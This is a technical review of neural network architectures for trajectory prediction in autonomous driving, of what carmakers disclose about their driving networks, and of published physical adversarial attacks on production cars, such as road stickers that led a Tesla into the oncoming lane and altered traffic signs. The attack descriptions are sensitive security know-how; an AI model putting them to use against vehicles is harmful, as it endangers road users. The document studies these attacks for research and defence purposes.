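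Transformers and graph networks have replaced CNNs more completely in motion prediction than in perception. However, most of the experiments that led to this shift changed several things at once, so it takes some care to tell how much the networks themselves contributed.

### Drawing the scene as an image

The older method, rasterization, draws the scene from above as a picture that an ordinary image CNN can process. Lanes, crosswalks and stop signs appear in set colours, and each road user appears as a box. The method draws one picture per past time step and stacks them.

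Gao and colleagues built a strong version of this method to compare with their own. For the in-house data, each picture had 400 by 400 pixels and covered 100 metres. Ten pictures with three colour channels each contain 4.8 million numbers, while 800 line segments can describe the same scene. A ResNet-18 processed the stack of pictures. The program then cut out the features around the vehicle of interest, averaged them and passed them to a small network that predicted its future positions.

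Rendering loses precision because each pixel covers 25 centimetres. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between two pictures, about half a pixel. Rendering also loses structure, since the stored map lists which lane leads into which, but in the picture these connections must be inferred from coloured pixels that touch or cross. Someone also has to choose the colours. Schofield, Mirkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Vectorized Representation Dreamer (VRD)*, add that the CNN also processes regions of the image that contain no useful information.

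Distance is also a problem. A car at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres, or 180 pixels, in three seconds, and the lane it will reach by then may matter more than its current one. Ngiam, Caine and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scene Transformer* that the local receptive field of a CNN makes such distant relations hard to capture.

Gao and colleagues' tests of their own CNN support this. Widening the filters from 3 to 7 pixels lowered the error at three seconds on Argoverse from 4.94 to 4.74 metres, but more than doubled the computation. Collecting features along the vehicle's whole observed track, instead of only at its current position, lowered the error to 4.49 metres with no listed increase in computation. A raster CNN can therefore do better with a good rule for where to collect features, but someone has to design that rule.

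### VectorNet

VectorNet, which Gao and colleagues published in 2020, skips the picture. It describes every lane boundary, crosswalk and track as a polyline, a chain of short straight pieces. Each piece becomes one vector

$$v_i = [\,s_i,\; e_i,\; a_i,\; j\,]$$

where $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the coordinates of its start and end, $a_i$ holds attributes such as the type of object, the time or the speed limit, and $j$ is the number of the polyline it belongs to. The coordinates are exact, and their origin is the last observed position of the vehicle whose path the model has to predict.

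The network then works on two levels. On the lower level, the vectors of one polyline form a small graph in which each is linked to all the others. One layer computes

$$v_i' = \left[\, g(v_i),\; \max_j g(v_j) \,\right]$$

Here $g$ is a small learned network, and the maximum applies to each feature separately. If two vectors give $(0.2, 0.9)$ and $(0.7, 0.1)$, the maximum is $(0.7, 0.9)$. The maximum doesn't depend on the order of the vectors and works for any number of them, so the same network can handle a short crosswalk and a long lane. After three such layers, a final maximum reduces the polyline to a single vector.

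At the upper level, the polylines exchange information through self-attention. The average scene in the in-house dataset has 76 polylines, so full attention among them needs 5,776 weights, whereas attention among all 795 original vectors would need about 632,000. VectorNet has one attention layer and uses its output only for the target vehicle, so it needs just 76 weights. A small network turns that output into a path.

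As a second training task, Gao and colleagues hide the features of some polylines and have VectorNet reconstruct them from the rest of the scene.

| Model | Parameters | Operations | In-house ADE | In-house error at 3 s | Argoverse ADE | Argoverse error at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best raster CNN | 246,000 | 10.56 billion | 0.63 m | 1.00 m | 1.96 m | 4.49 m |
| VectorNet without reconstruction task | 72,000 | 0.041 billion per target | 0.70 m | 1.05 m | 1.72 m | 3.84 m |
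| VectorNet | 72,000 | 0.041 billion per target | 0.66 m | 1.00 m | 1.66 m | 3.67 m |

On the in-house data, VectorNet and the CNN had the same error at three seconds, and the CNN had a slightly lower average error. On Argoverse, VectorNet's error at three seconds was 18% lower than the CNN's. The text of the paper gives 12%, which doesn't match its tables. VectorNet also had 71% fewer parameters, not counting the part that outputs the path.

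VectorNet's saving in computation over the CNN shrinks as the number of target vehicles grows, because VectorNet re-centers its coordinates on each target and repeats its computation, while the CNN processes its image once for all of them. With 30 vehicles, about the average in the in-house data, VectorNet needs 1.2 billion operations, roughly a ninth of the CNN's. The saving would disappear at about 260 vehicles, which is more than most junctions hold.

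VectorNet clearly outperformed the CNN on Argoverse but not on the in-house dataset. Gao and colleagues point out that many vehicles in the in-house data were stationary and so easy to predict, whereas Argoverse selects interesting cases such as merging and crossing. That explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in size. The in-house data had 2.2 million training tracks and Argoverse had 211,000 training sequences, so the CNN may just have needed more examples than Argoverse provided.

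The comparison is fair in one important way, since both methods used the same map features. But VectorNet uses vectors instead of an image and a graph network instead of a CNN, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. VectorNet was also the only method trained on the reconstruction task, which accounts for 0.17 metres of the 0.82-metre gap between the methods on Argoverse.

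Other tests in the paper suggest that VectorNet's strength was in encoding the map. Without the reconstruction task, adding the map to the target's own track cut the Argoverse error from 5.24 to 3.94 metres. Adding the tracks of other road users lowered it only to 3.84. A second attention layer made almost no difference, while using three layers within the polylines instead of one lowered the full model's error from 3.89 to 3.67. These results are decent evidence for using vector inputs and processing each polyline as a unit, but rather weak evidence for attention.

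### Lanes as a graph

VectorNet's attention treats all polylines alike. It has to learn from coordinates which lane continues into which, although the map already lists this. Liang and colleagues used that list directly in LaneGCN, also from 2020. Its nodes are short pieces of lane, and its edges have types: predecessor, successor, left neighbour and right neighbour. In simplified form, a layer computes

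$$h_i' = W_0 h_i + \sum_r W_r \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} h_j$$

where $r$ runs over the edge types and $N_r(i)$ is the set of nodes linked to $i$ by an edge of type $r$. The matrix $W_r$ depends only on the type of edge, much as a filter weight in a CNN depends only on the offset. LaneGCN is in effect a convolution along the road.

For the car at the junction, the successor edges lead into the lane straight ahead and the lanes that turn off, which are the likely routes. These edges help less in predicting the path of a pedestrian, who can step off the kerb anywhere.

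*LaneRCNN* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives each road user its own small lane graph, which encodes the user's past motion and the surrounding lanes. These local graphs exchange messages through a shared graph of the whole road network. The design took first place on the Argoverse leaderboard, so for a while networks that passed messages along lanes were the best published predictors.

### Attention over road users and time

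Scene Transformer, by Ngiam and colleagues at Google and Waymo, dropped the lane edges. It arranges its data as a table with one row per road user, one column per time step and a feature vector in each cell. The cells for future time steps are hidden, and the model fills them in.

With 30 road users and the 50 time steps of an Argoverse sequence, there are 1,500 cells, so full self-attention among them would need 1,500² = 2.25 million attention weights per head. Scene Transformer needs far fewer because it alternates between two kinds of layer. In one, each road user attends only to its own row, which needs 30 × 50² = 75,000 weights. In the other, road users attend to each other within each time step, which needs 50 × 30² = 45,000. Further layers use cross-attention to bring in the map.

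Ngiam and colleagues compared alternating and full attention within the same model, which isolates the effect of this architectural choice. Alternating attention, which is more restricted and needs less computation, had a minADE of 0.609 metres on the Argoverse validation set, compared with 0.639 for full attention. It probably did better because it preserves each car's identity. With full attention, two cars of the same type have identical empty cells for the future, so the model gives both the same output. Alternating attention includes attention along each car's row, which connects the empty cells to that car's past.

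In 2021, Ngiam and colleagues compiled the published Argoverse test set results shown in the table below. Each model predicts six candidate paths. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no candidate ends within 2 metres of the true endpoint.

| Model | Main design | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOME | CNN on a rendered image | 0.94 m | 1.45 m | 0.10 |
| LaneGCN | Lane graph | 0.87 m | 1.36 m | 0.16 |
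| mmTransformer | Transformer | 0.84 m | 1.34 m | 0.15 |
| Scene Transformer | Transformer | 0.80 m | 1.23 m | 0.13 |

Scene Transformer had the smallest distance errors, but HOME, which applied convolution to a rendered image, had the lowest miss rate. HOME outputs a heat map of likely endpoints and picks candidates that cover it well, which helps lower the miss rate. The output format could evidently matter more than the choice of network.

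On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a raster CNN performed worse than both Scene Transformer and a baseline built on an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Its minADE for vehicles was 1.47 metres, compared with 1.17 for Scene Transformer and 1.34 for the LSTM baseline. The CNN's name, SimpleCNNOnRaster, suggests a basic model, so it may not represent the best that convolution could do.

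One of the largest gains in the paper came from changing the training loss. A model that forecasts each road user separately may predict that a car crosses a junction and that a pedestrian walks in front of it at the same time. Without changing the architecture, Ngiam and colleagues trained the network to predict complete scenes, so that the car goes first in one predicted future and the pedestrian goes first in another. This reduced the final error for interacting pairs of road users that included vehicles from 5.04 to 4.08 metres.

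### Less structure as models grow

In *Wayformer*, Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2022) asked how much hand-built structure a motion predictor needs. Most earlier models had a separate encoder for each kind of input, such as tracks, lanes and traffic lights. The simplest version of Wayformer turns all these inputs into tokens and processes them with one transformer. The only map structure left is a rule that selects the road segments closest to the vehicle of interest.

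They trained models with 300,000 to 20 million parameters and compared this early fusion with late fusion, in which each input type has its own encoder, and with a mixture of the two. Late fusion gave the best accuracy for its speed in models that ran in less than 16 milliseconds. The mixture was best between 16 and 32 milliseconds, and early fusion caught up above that. At equal parameter counts, early fusion was best among small models, but the choice mattered less as the models grew.

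This is a reason to be careful with VectorNet's result, since Gao and colleagues compared networks of 72,000 and 246,000 parameters. A structural advantage at that size might shrink in a network a hundred times larger. Wayformer's results can't show whether this happens with CNNs, because all its variants used attention.

To make Wayformer fast enough for a car, Nayakanti and colleagues reduced the input by having a smaller set of learned queries gather information from it in the first layer. This shortened the running time with little loss of accuracy. Alternating attention between time and space, as in Scene Transformer, improved accuracy for early and late fusion but sped up only late fusion, because the other designs had to copy the lane tokens for every time step.

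### Queries for possible destinations

A driver at a junction may turn left or go straight, and the average of those two paths leads into the corner between them. Predictors therefore output several candidate paths. Training usually corrects only the candidate closest to the true path, which can leave little signal for improving the others.

The Motion Transformer (MTR), published by Shi and colleagues in 2022, assigns each candidate path to a fixed area. Its decoder starts from a set of intention points, which are typical endpoints of trajectories in the training data. It turns each point into a learned query, uses cross-attention to gather features of the map and other road users, and outputs one path with a probability for each query. These motion queries play a similar role to DETR3D's object queries.

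*Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports that Shi and colleagues replaced the typical endpoints used as starting points with an even 8 by 8 grid over the area a road user could reach, and all the scores became significantly worse. The test changed only the starting points, so it doesn't compare attention with anything else.

According to *LiMTR* (2024), MTR's encoder lets each element attend only to nearby ones, which saves computation and preserves the local structure of the scene. Shi and colleagues call this encoder a transformer, but in the terms used earlier it is a graph attention network on a graph of nearest neighbours.

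*Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025) includes a table showing that MTR and its successors won Waymo's yearly motion prediction challenge three times in a row. Between the 2022 and 2024 winners, minADE fell from 0.605 to 0.555 metres, and mAP rose from 0.413 to 0.486. Here, mAP measures how well a model's probabilities match what happened, averaged over kinds of manoeuvre such as going straight or turning left. All three winners used transformers, so the improvement came from changes within that family of models.

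### Coordinates relative to each element

VectorNet and Wayformer recompute the scene around every target vehicle, which becomes slow in dense traffic. Scene Transformer uses one coordinate frame for the whole scene, so it processes the scene only once. However, a left turn towards the north and a left turn towards the east then have different coordinates, and the network has to learn both.

QCNet (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems. It describes each lane piece and each road user in that element's own frame, and it attaches the relation between two elements to the link between them. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026), in *MoCAR*, adopt the same scheme and write the link from element $u$ to element $v$ as

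$$r_{u \to v} = \left[\, \|p_u - p_v\|,\; \angle(d_v,\, p_u - p_v),\; \theta_u - \theta_v,\; \Delta t \,\right]$$

The entries are the distance, the direction of $u$ relative to $v$'s heading $d_v$, the difference between the two headings $\theta$, and the time between the two states. Suppose a car is driving east and a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead and 15 metres to its left, facing south. The distance is 25 metres, the direction is 37 degrees to the left, and the difference in heading is 90 degrees to the right. If the whole junction were moved to another city and turned by 30 degrees, none of these numbers would change.

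A CNN's ordinary shared filters can handle shifted scenes but not rotated ones. QCNet handles both, using edge features, one of the traditional tools of graph networks. *Words in Motion* (2024) describes HPTR, another predictor from 2023, as combining pairwise coordinates with attention to the nearest neighbours, but still classes it as a motion transformer.

### Motion as a sequence of tokens

MotionLM, which Seff and colleagues at Waymo published in 2023, treats forecasting like text generation. Vanhoucke's *Foundation models For autonomous driving* compares trajectories to sentences whose words are small movements. Each token represents a small displacement on the ground relative to the previous one, so a car at steady speed can repeat the same token.

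Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, use the same design and give its probability model:

$$p(A_1, \dots, A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{m=1}^{M} p\left(a_t^m \mid A_{<t},\, S\right)$$

Here, $S$ is the scene, $a_t^m$ is the token of road user $m$ at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ is the set of all road users' tokens before that step. The models predict 176 tokens for eight road users over eleven seconds, or one per road user every half second. Road users choose independently within a step, but at the next step each can react to what the others did. For example, a pedestrian can wait if a car edges forward.

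The model samples tokens from a probability distribution, so it can predict a left turn in one sample and straight travel in another without fixed intention points. Baniodeh and colleagues draw many samples and group similar ones to get a short list of candidates. The method is slower at run time because the decoder predicts the future one step at a time.

### Waymo's scaling study

Copying the design of a language model lets researchers ask a question from language modelling, whether performance improves predictably with more computation. To test this, Baniodeh and colleagues, all then at Waymo, collected 447,000 hours of human driving and trained 84 transformers with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of training computation.

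At each level of computation, the researchers looked for the best balance between model size and number of training examples. The best parameter count grew with computation $C$ as $C^{0.63}$, and the best number of examples as $C^{0.44}$. With ten times the computation, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. It is about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same amount of computation, which makes it easier to run in a car.

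The loss of the best models fell as a power law in computation, and a version with a constant floor fitted better:

$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty \qquad (b < 0)$$

The floor $L_\infty$ could mean that traffic is partly unpredictable, however good the model. Baniodeh and colleagues also suspect more ordinary causes, including the limited scene description that the models receive and overlap between training examples. They cut these examples from the same 30-second recordings at 1.5-second intervals.

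They then tested whether a lower loss meant better driving. After a short extra training phase, each model drove a simulated car for 30 seconds per scenario among recorded and simulated road users. Ten times a second, the model sampled 128 plans, chose one that agreed well with the others and made progress along the route, and carried out the start of it. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much more or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training computation grew.

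This seems to conflict with the tests of UniAD and VAD, where models that scored well on recorded drives drove poorly in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues explain that earlier studies compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective, any of which could break the link between scores on recorded drives and scores in simulation. Within one family of models, both scores improved together. They acknowledge that their range of computation, a little over a factor of 100, is too narrow to establish a power law for failures.

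The study is good evidence that enlarging this kind of transformer improves its results, which may be reason enough for a company to keep using it. But it can't show that transformers scale better than the alternatives, because it tested no CNN or graph network. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that a simple architecture with few built-in assumptions helped to produce the closed-loop result, but they didn't compare it with a more structured one. They also cite work from 2017 that found power laws for several architectures in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, so power laws are not specific to transformers. A raster CNN trained on 447,000 hours of driving might also improve steadily, perhaps from a worse starting point or at a slower rate.

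### The leaderboards in 2026

Argoverse 2, the larger successor to Argoverse, has 250,000 scenarios from six cities. A model receives five seconds of history and must predict the next six. The scores below are from a table that Xu and colleagues published in October 2026. They chose which results to include and left out ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models.

| Model | Main design | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
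|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDGT | Graph transformer | 0.84 m | 1.60 m | 0.21 |
| MTR | Transformer with intention points | 0.73 m | 1.44 m | 0.15 |
| HeteroGCN | Graph convolution with a recurrent network | 0.69 m | 1.34 m | 0.18 |
| QCNet | Attention with relative coordinates | 0.65 m | 1.29 m | 0.16 |
| DeMo | Separate queries for direction and movement over time | 0.61 m | 1.17 m | 0.13 |
| DONUT | Step-by-step decoder with refinement | 0.63 m | 1.16 m | 0.14 |
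| MoCAR | Step-by-step decoder with continuous motion codes | 0.62 m | 1.17 m | 0.13 |

This selection includes no raster CNNs. The minFDE values of DeMo, DONUT and MoCAR are within 1 centimetre of each other. MoCAR, the newest, resembles MotionLM but uses continuous codes instead of discrete tokens, each code describing 1.5 seconds of movement.

Differences of this size are weak evidence about architecture. When Xu and colleagues trained MoCAR's components on forecasting alone, without the extra losses that shape its motion codes, minFDE on the validation set rose from 1.17 to 1.27 metres. This 0.10-metre increase came from the training method and is nearly as large as the gap between QCNet and the leaders. Ensembling also affects scores. With a single candidate path, QCNet's final error on the test set is 4.30 metres in Xu and colleagues' table but 3.96 in Schofield and colleagues', probably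 because the second figure is for an ensemble.

Rankings also changed when Xu and colleagues took models trained on Argoverse 2 and ran them on the original Argoverse without retraining. DeMo, which had tied with MoCAR for second place, came last of the four models, with a minFDE of 2.03 metres, compared with 1.55 for QCNet and 1.24 for MoCAR. Average errors also understate the error in difficult cases. In the roughly 3,000 validation cases with a turn of at least 45 degrees, MoCAR's minFDE was 1.99 metres, compared with 1.07 in the rest.

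Predicting the whole path at once is still faster. On the same graphics processor, QCNet took 36 milliseconds per scene, MoCAR took 67 and DONUT took 127.

HeteroGCN, from 2023, still uses graph convolution, the older kind of graph network, and applies it to a graph that changes over time. Its two distance errors in the table are lower than MTR's, but its miss rate is not. This is some evidence that attention is not always better, but MTR was tested on a different dataset, where it had to predict further ahead from less history.

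In 2026, 陈, 张 and colleagues still used a separate graph attention network in *基于Transformer与图注意力网络的车辆轨迹预测模型*. A transformer processes each vehicle's past motion, and the graph network then links the target vehicle to up to eight neighbours on a highway. The model's error five seconds ahead was 49% lower than that of a published model that handles the neighbours with convolution, although the convolutional model was slightly better over the first two seconds.

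Removing the graph network raised the error at five seconds to 6.68 metres, the largest increase from removing any component. The paper concludes that the transformer can't fully replace it. But the forecast appears to get information about the neighbours only through the graph network, so removing it shows that the neighbours matter, which hardly anyone doubts. Replacing the graph network with plain self-attention among the nine vehicles would have been more informative.

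In the models with the best scores, graph networks have mostly become part of the transformer. MoCAR, for example, rebuilds a local graph around the predicted position at every step of its forecast, with links to nearby lanes, nearby road users, earlier moments and the other candidate futures. It then applies attention along those links, using relative coordinates as edge features. Designers still decide which elements can exchange information and what each link contains, as they do for a traditional graph network. Attention has largely replaced the fixed rule for combining messages, but none of these benchmarks tests how much accuracy came from that change.

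## What is public about the networks in commercial vehicles

Leaderboards list the networks researchers submit, which can be quite different from the ones companies put in their cars. Few companies publish the networks they sell. Most public information comes from blog posts, talks and interviews in which companies describe their own products, and outsiders can rarely check the details.

### Waymo's three-part model

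Waymo runs robotaxis without a human driver. The fullest account of its software is its December 2025 blog post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that the post followed a few deadly incidents involving pets, although a spokesperson said Waymo wrote it for AI researchers, not in response to bad press.

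By Waymo's account, the driving model has three parts:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It outputs objects along with embeddings, learned vectors that can carry details a list of objects leaves out.
2. A driving vision-language model (VLM), which processes images and text together, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini model and its own driving data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the VLM can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.
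3. A world decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do, draw a map and generate paths for the car.

This model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo distils it, using the large "teacher" network to train a smaller "student". In the usual form of distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives another car at a junction a 70% chance of crossing and a 30% chance of slowing, the student learns both numbers, whereas a recording shows only what the car did. Waymo says the onboard network mirrors the structure of the large one but doesn't give the size of either. Testing an attack on the teacher wouldn't establish how the student responds to it.

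A separate layer in the car then checks the proposed path. According to Waymo, the model's structured outputs, such as objects and road features, make this check possible, and the world decoder also produces signals for it. The check therefore seems to depend at least partly on the networks it is checking. This matters for manipulated inputs because a check against the encoder's objects can reject a path that runs into a detected pedestrian, but not one that runs into a pedestrian the encoder missed.

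Gemini is a transformer, and so were the models in Waymo's scaling study, but the post doesn't name the type of network in the encoder or the decoder. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that the encoder resembles MoST, a 2024 Waymo research design that learns a vector for each object, but labels this a guess. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a slide deck by the head of Waymo's machine learning platform, shows the same three parts and adds text prompts as an input and written rationales as an output, but it doesn't name the layers either.

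### Single networks at Tesla and Wayve

Tesla says it uses one large network for the whole driving task. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the head of its AI team, said that the network takes in raw video and other sensor data and outputs the next action, with no explicit perception stage. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla introduced this design for city driving in 2024 and extended it to the rest of its driving at the end of September that year.

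Elluswamy's main reason for using a single network is that people's preferences are hard to write as code. For example, to avoid a large puddle, a car may have to enter the oncoming lane, which is sensible if the road is empty and visibility is good. He also argues that separating perception from planning loses information, such as how uncertain a detection was, and that a single network has a more predictable running time. These reasons are plausible, but his evidence is mostly driving clips that Tesla selected, and he didn't show the old and new systems on the same routes.

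In a post quoted by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy wrote that gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Steering errors therefore help train perception, as in UniAD and VAD. But Waymo also trains its three parts together this way. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted by Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" describes how a network is trained, not how it is built. Engineers can train a CNN, a transformer or a mixture of the two end to end, so the label does not show whether a network uses attention.

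Elluswamy gave one clue about the architecture. He estimated that 30 seconds of video from seven or eight 5-megapixel cameras, together with the other inputs, could amount to two billion tokens, which the network has to reduce to about two, the next steering and acceleration commands. Full self-attention among two billion tokens would need $4 \times 10^{18}$ attention weights per head, far more than any car's computer could handle. The network must therefore shrink its input early or restrict attention heavily. Convolution, pooling or a small set of learned queries could shrink the input, but Elluswamy didn't say which method Tesla uses.

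In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) said that Tesla had shipped its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles. Each car has two chips that run copies of the network and cross-check each other. This protects against a broken chip, but both copies would probably make the same mistake if they received the same misleading image.

Wayve, a British company, sells driving software to carmakers. An undated Wayve presentation describes an end-to-end system built on a "multimodal" foundation model that needs no high-definition map and works with different sensors and chips. Understanding AI calls the model transformer-based. It also found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram, but no explanation of what it does. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, says that robotaxi trials with Uber start in 2026 and that consumers will be able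 to buy cars with the software from 2027. Nissan is a customer, and ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that its 2025 prototype combined Wayve's software with Nissan's own perception technology, which uses lidar. Even a full description of Wayve's network might therefore not cover the whole system in a Nissan.

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto comes closer to naming a type of network. *对话理想汽车谢炎、詹锟* (胥, 2026), a report on a press session with the company's technology chief and the head of its foundation model, describes a shift towards camera-based driving, with lidar kept as a safety backstop. It names "3D-ViT" as key to catching up with Tesla. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that treats patches of an image as tokens. This label doesn't exclude convolution, because a standard vision transformer first multiplies every patch by the same matrix, which is a convolution whose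 filter moves one patch at a time.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a VLM that has already learned from large collections of images and text. Developers then train it on driving records so that it outputs actions. In one common design, the model writes a short piece of reasoning $r$ before the action $a$, both as series of tokens:

$$p(r, a \mid c, q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid r_{<i}, c, q)\; \prod_t p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, r, c, q)$$

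Here $c$ is the camera input and $q$ is a text prompt, such as a route instruction. The second product resembles MotionLM's prediction of movement tokens, except that the action also depends on the written reasoning. If the model writes that cones block the road ahead, a turn becomes more likely.

The main benefit of using a vision-language model (VLM) is its general knowledge. Driving records contain very few burning vehicles or police officers directing traffic around a crash, but a VLM has probably learned about both elsewhere. Waymo tried the approach in EMMA, a 2024 research model built on Gemini that maps camera data directly to planned paths. According to Understanding AI, the EMMA paper reported poor spatial reasoning and high computing requirements, and Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called such a design "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Dolgov has a commercial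 interest in defending Waymo's product, but the company also has direct experience with this approach from building EMMA.

Speed is another problem. If each token took 20 milliseconds, 50 tokens of reasoning would delay the action by a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. Waymo deals with this by running the VLM beside the faster encoder and leaving the path to the world decoder, so its driving VLM is not a VLA in the strict sense. Tesla's network can also produce reasoning tokens, and Elluswamy said that it can skip them when a situation doesn't need detailed thought. He hasn't said in these talks whether Tesla built the network on an existing VLM.

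Elluswamy argues that engineers can use the network's reasoning and extra outputs, such as detected vehicles and traffic lights, to trace why an action was wrong, and that this helps to guarantee performance in rare situations. This should help with debugging, but "guarantee" seems too strong because a network can describe traffic cones correctly and still steer badly. Text prompts also give attackers another input to target, and researchers have already attacked research models of this kind.

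### No published attack results

Waymo's post and Elluswamy's talks don't give the number or type of layers, say which parts still use convolution, or report any test with adversarial examples. They do describe simulators for testing rare events. Waymo's generates scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, and Tesla's can make a nearby vehicle cut across the car's path, which Elluswamy calls an adversarial event. Good results on such scenes, like good results in rain or noise, would be weak evidence of resistance to attack.

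UN Regulation 155 and ISO/PAS 8800 don't require makers to publish evidence that their networks withstand attack, and the Waymo and Tesla accounts include none. Regulation 155, which applies in the EU, Japan and other countries but not in the United States, makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types. Makers must assess the risks to each type, add protections, test them and keep watching for attacks after sale. The regulation's list of threats includes spoofed messages and tampered software updates, but it sets no test with adversarial patches and no minimum robust accuracy, so whether these are covered largely depends on the maker's own risk assessment. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from 2024 on the safety of AI in road vehicles, asks makers to document an argument, with evidence, that an AI system meets its safety requirements. That argument can include robustness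 to altered inputs.

### Security tests on production cars

Independent researchers have attacked a few production cars. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Tesla Model S 75 running 2018 software. The researchers first tried to make the car miss a lane marking. They succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and they concluded that the lane recognition was quite robust. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly hidden lane lines.

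The opposite attack was easier. The car's lane recognition misidentified a few small stickers on the road at a junction as the continuation of its lane, and the automatic steering followed them into the oncoming lane. Tencent Keen Security Lab reported no success rate, so the test shows that this could happen but not how reliably. The researchers blamed the wider system as well as the network, because the car relied on camera-based lane recognition alone and did not reject a lane that led into oncoming traffic. In comments that the lab published, Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", since drivers can override the system at any time and should be ready to do so. That argument does not apply to a robotaxi without a driver to override the system.

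In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial sign recognizer in real driving conditions, even though the attackers had no access to its network.

A larger study, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, suggests that such successes don't generalize well. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, whose names they withheld. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector and generated each on two public convolutional models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, three times per version. All the cars recognized the unaltered signs every time.

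| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Car remembers a sign after it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | STOP | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | STOP | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs. Overall, 2 of 30 combinations succeeded, or 6.7%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

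Wang and colleagues think that memory explains much of the difference. When they showed a sign to cars C2, C3 and C4 for as little as one second and then hid it for up to a minute, the cars still registered it on reaching the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach, whereas a fake sign needs to be detected only once. If an attack works with independent probability $p_k$ in each distance range $k$, then

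$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_k p_k, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_k (1 - p_k)$$

With five ranges and a 50% chance of success in each, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the fake-sign attack 97%. In tests on six published detectors, accounting for memory lowered the average success rate of transferred hiding attacks from 39.1% to 12.6%.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, however. C1, the only car without memory, resisted all six attacks, while C2, which has it, was the only car that failed. The low test speed may also have helped. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so its camera has more chances to detect the sign.

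The study also ran each combination only three times, and an attack with a true success rate of 63% would still fail all three about 5% of the time. The paper estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, while the study tested one model from each of four brands.

These results don't establish which architecture each car uses. The attacks came from convolutional detectors, so C2's results may differ from the other cars' because it has a similar CNN and they don't. The difference could equally come from C2's camera, its training data or how confident it must be before it reports a sign, and its 25 mph detection withstood all six attacks. One of the six published detectors was DETR, a transformer, but the reported average covers all six, so it doesn't show whether DETR did better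 or worse than the others.

The 2018 Tesla software predates the first widely used vision transformers, so its lane network was almost certainly convolutional. Tesla has since replaced that software, and nobody ran the same sticker test on a transformer in the same car. A maker would have to test whether the architecture makes a difference, because outsiders with a finished car can't swap the network while keeping the cameras, training data and decision rules the same, or attack each version with full knowledge of its weights.

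## What theory predicts about convolution, attention and message passing under attack

Researchers can easily replace one kind of layer with another on paper, though not in a finished car, and calculate how each responds to the same altered input. These calculations explain how an attack can spread through a network, but they are much less useful for predicting which trained network is easier to fool, partly because the theoretical arguments support opposite predictions.

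### How far one altered element reaches

If an attacker changes a single pixel in the input to a stack of 3-by-3 convolutions whose filters move one position at a time, the change can affect a 7-by-7 block of outputs after three layers. For a 224-by-224 image, that is 49 of 50,176 positions, or about 0.1%. The other outputs stay the same whatever the attacker does to that pixel.

In a vision transformer, the pixel belongs to one token, and a single attention layer can carry the change to every output. How much changes depends on the softmax. If four tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.25. If the attacker raises one token's score by 5, its weight becomes

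$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} = \frac{148.4}{151.4} \approx 0.98$$

and the output is almost a copy of that token's value vector. A convolutional layer, with its fixed weights, can't do this.

To raise a score by 5 when keys have 64 entries, an attacker has to raise the dot product of query and key by 40. For a query of length 8, that means moving the key by at least 5 in the query's direction. The same key may not score as high with other tokens' queries. Attention can also reduce an attack's effect. If the network has learned to score a strange-looking token 5 below the other three, that token's weight is about 0.2%, and its value vector barely affects the output.

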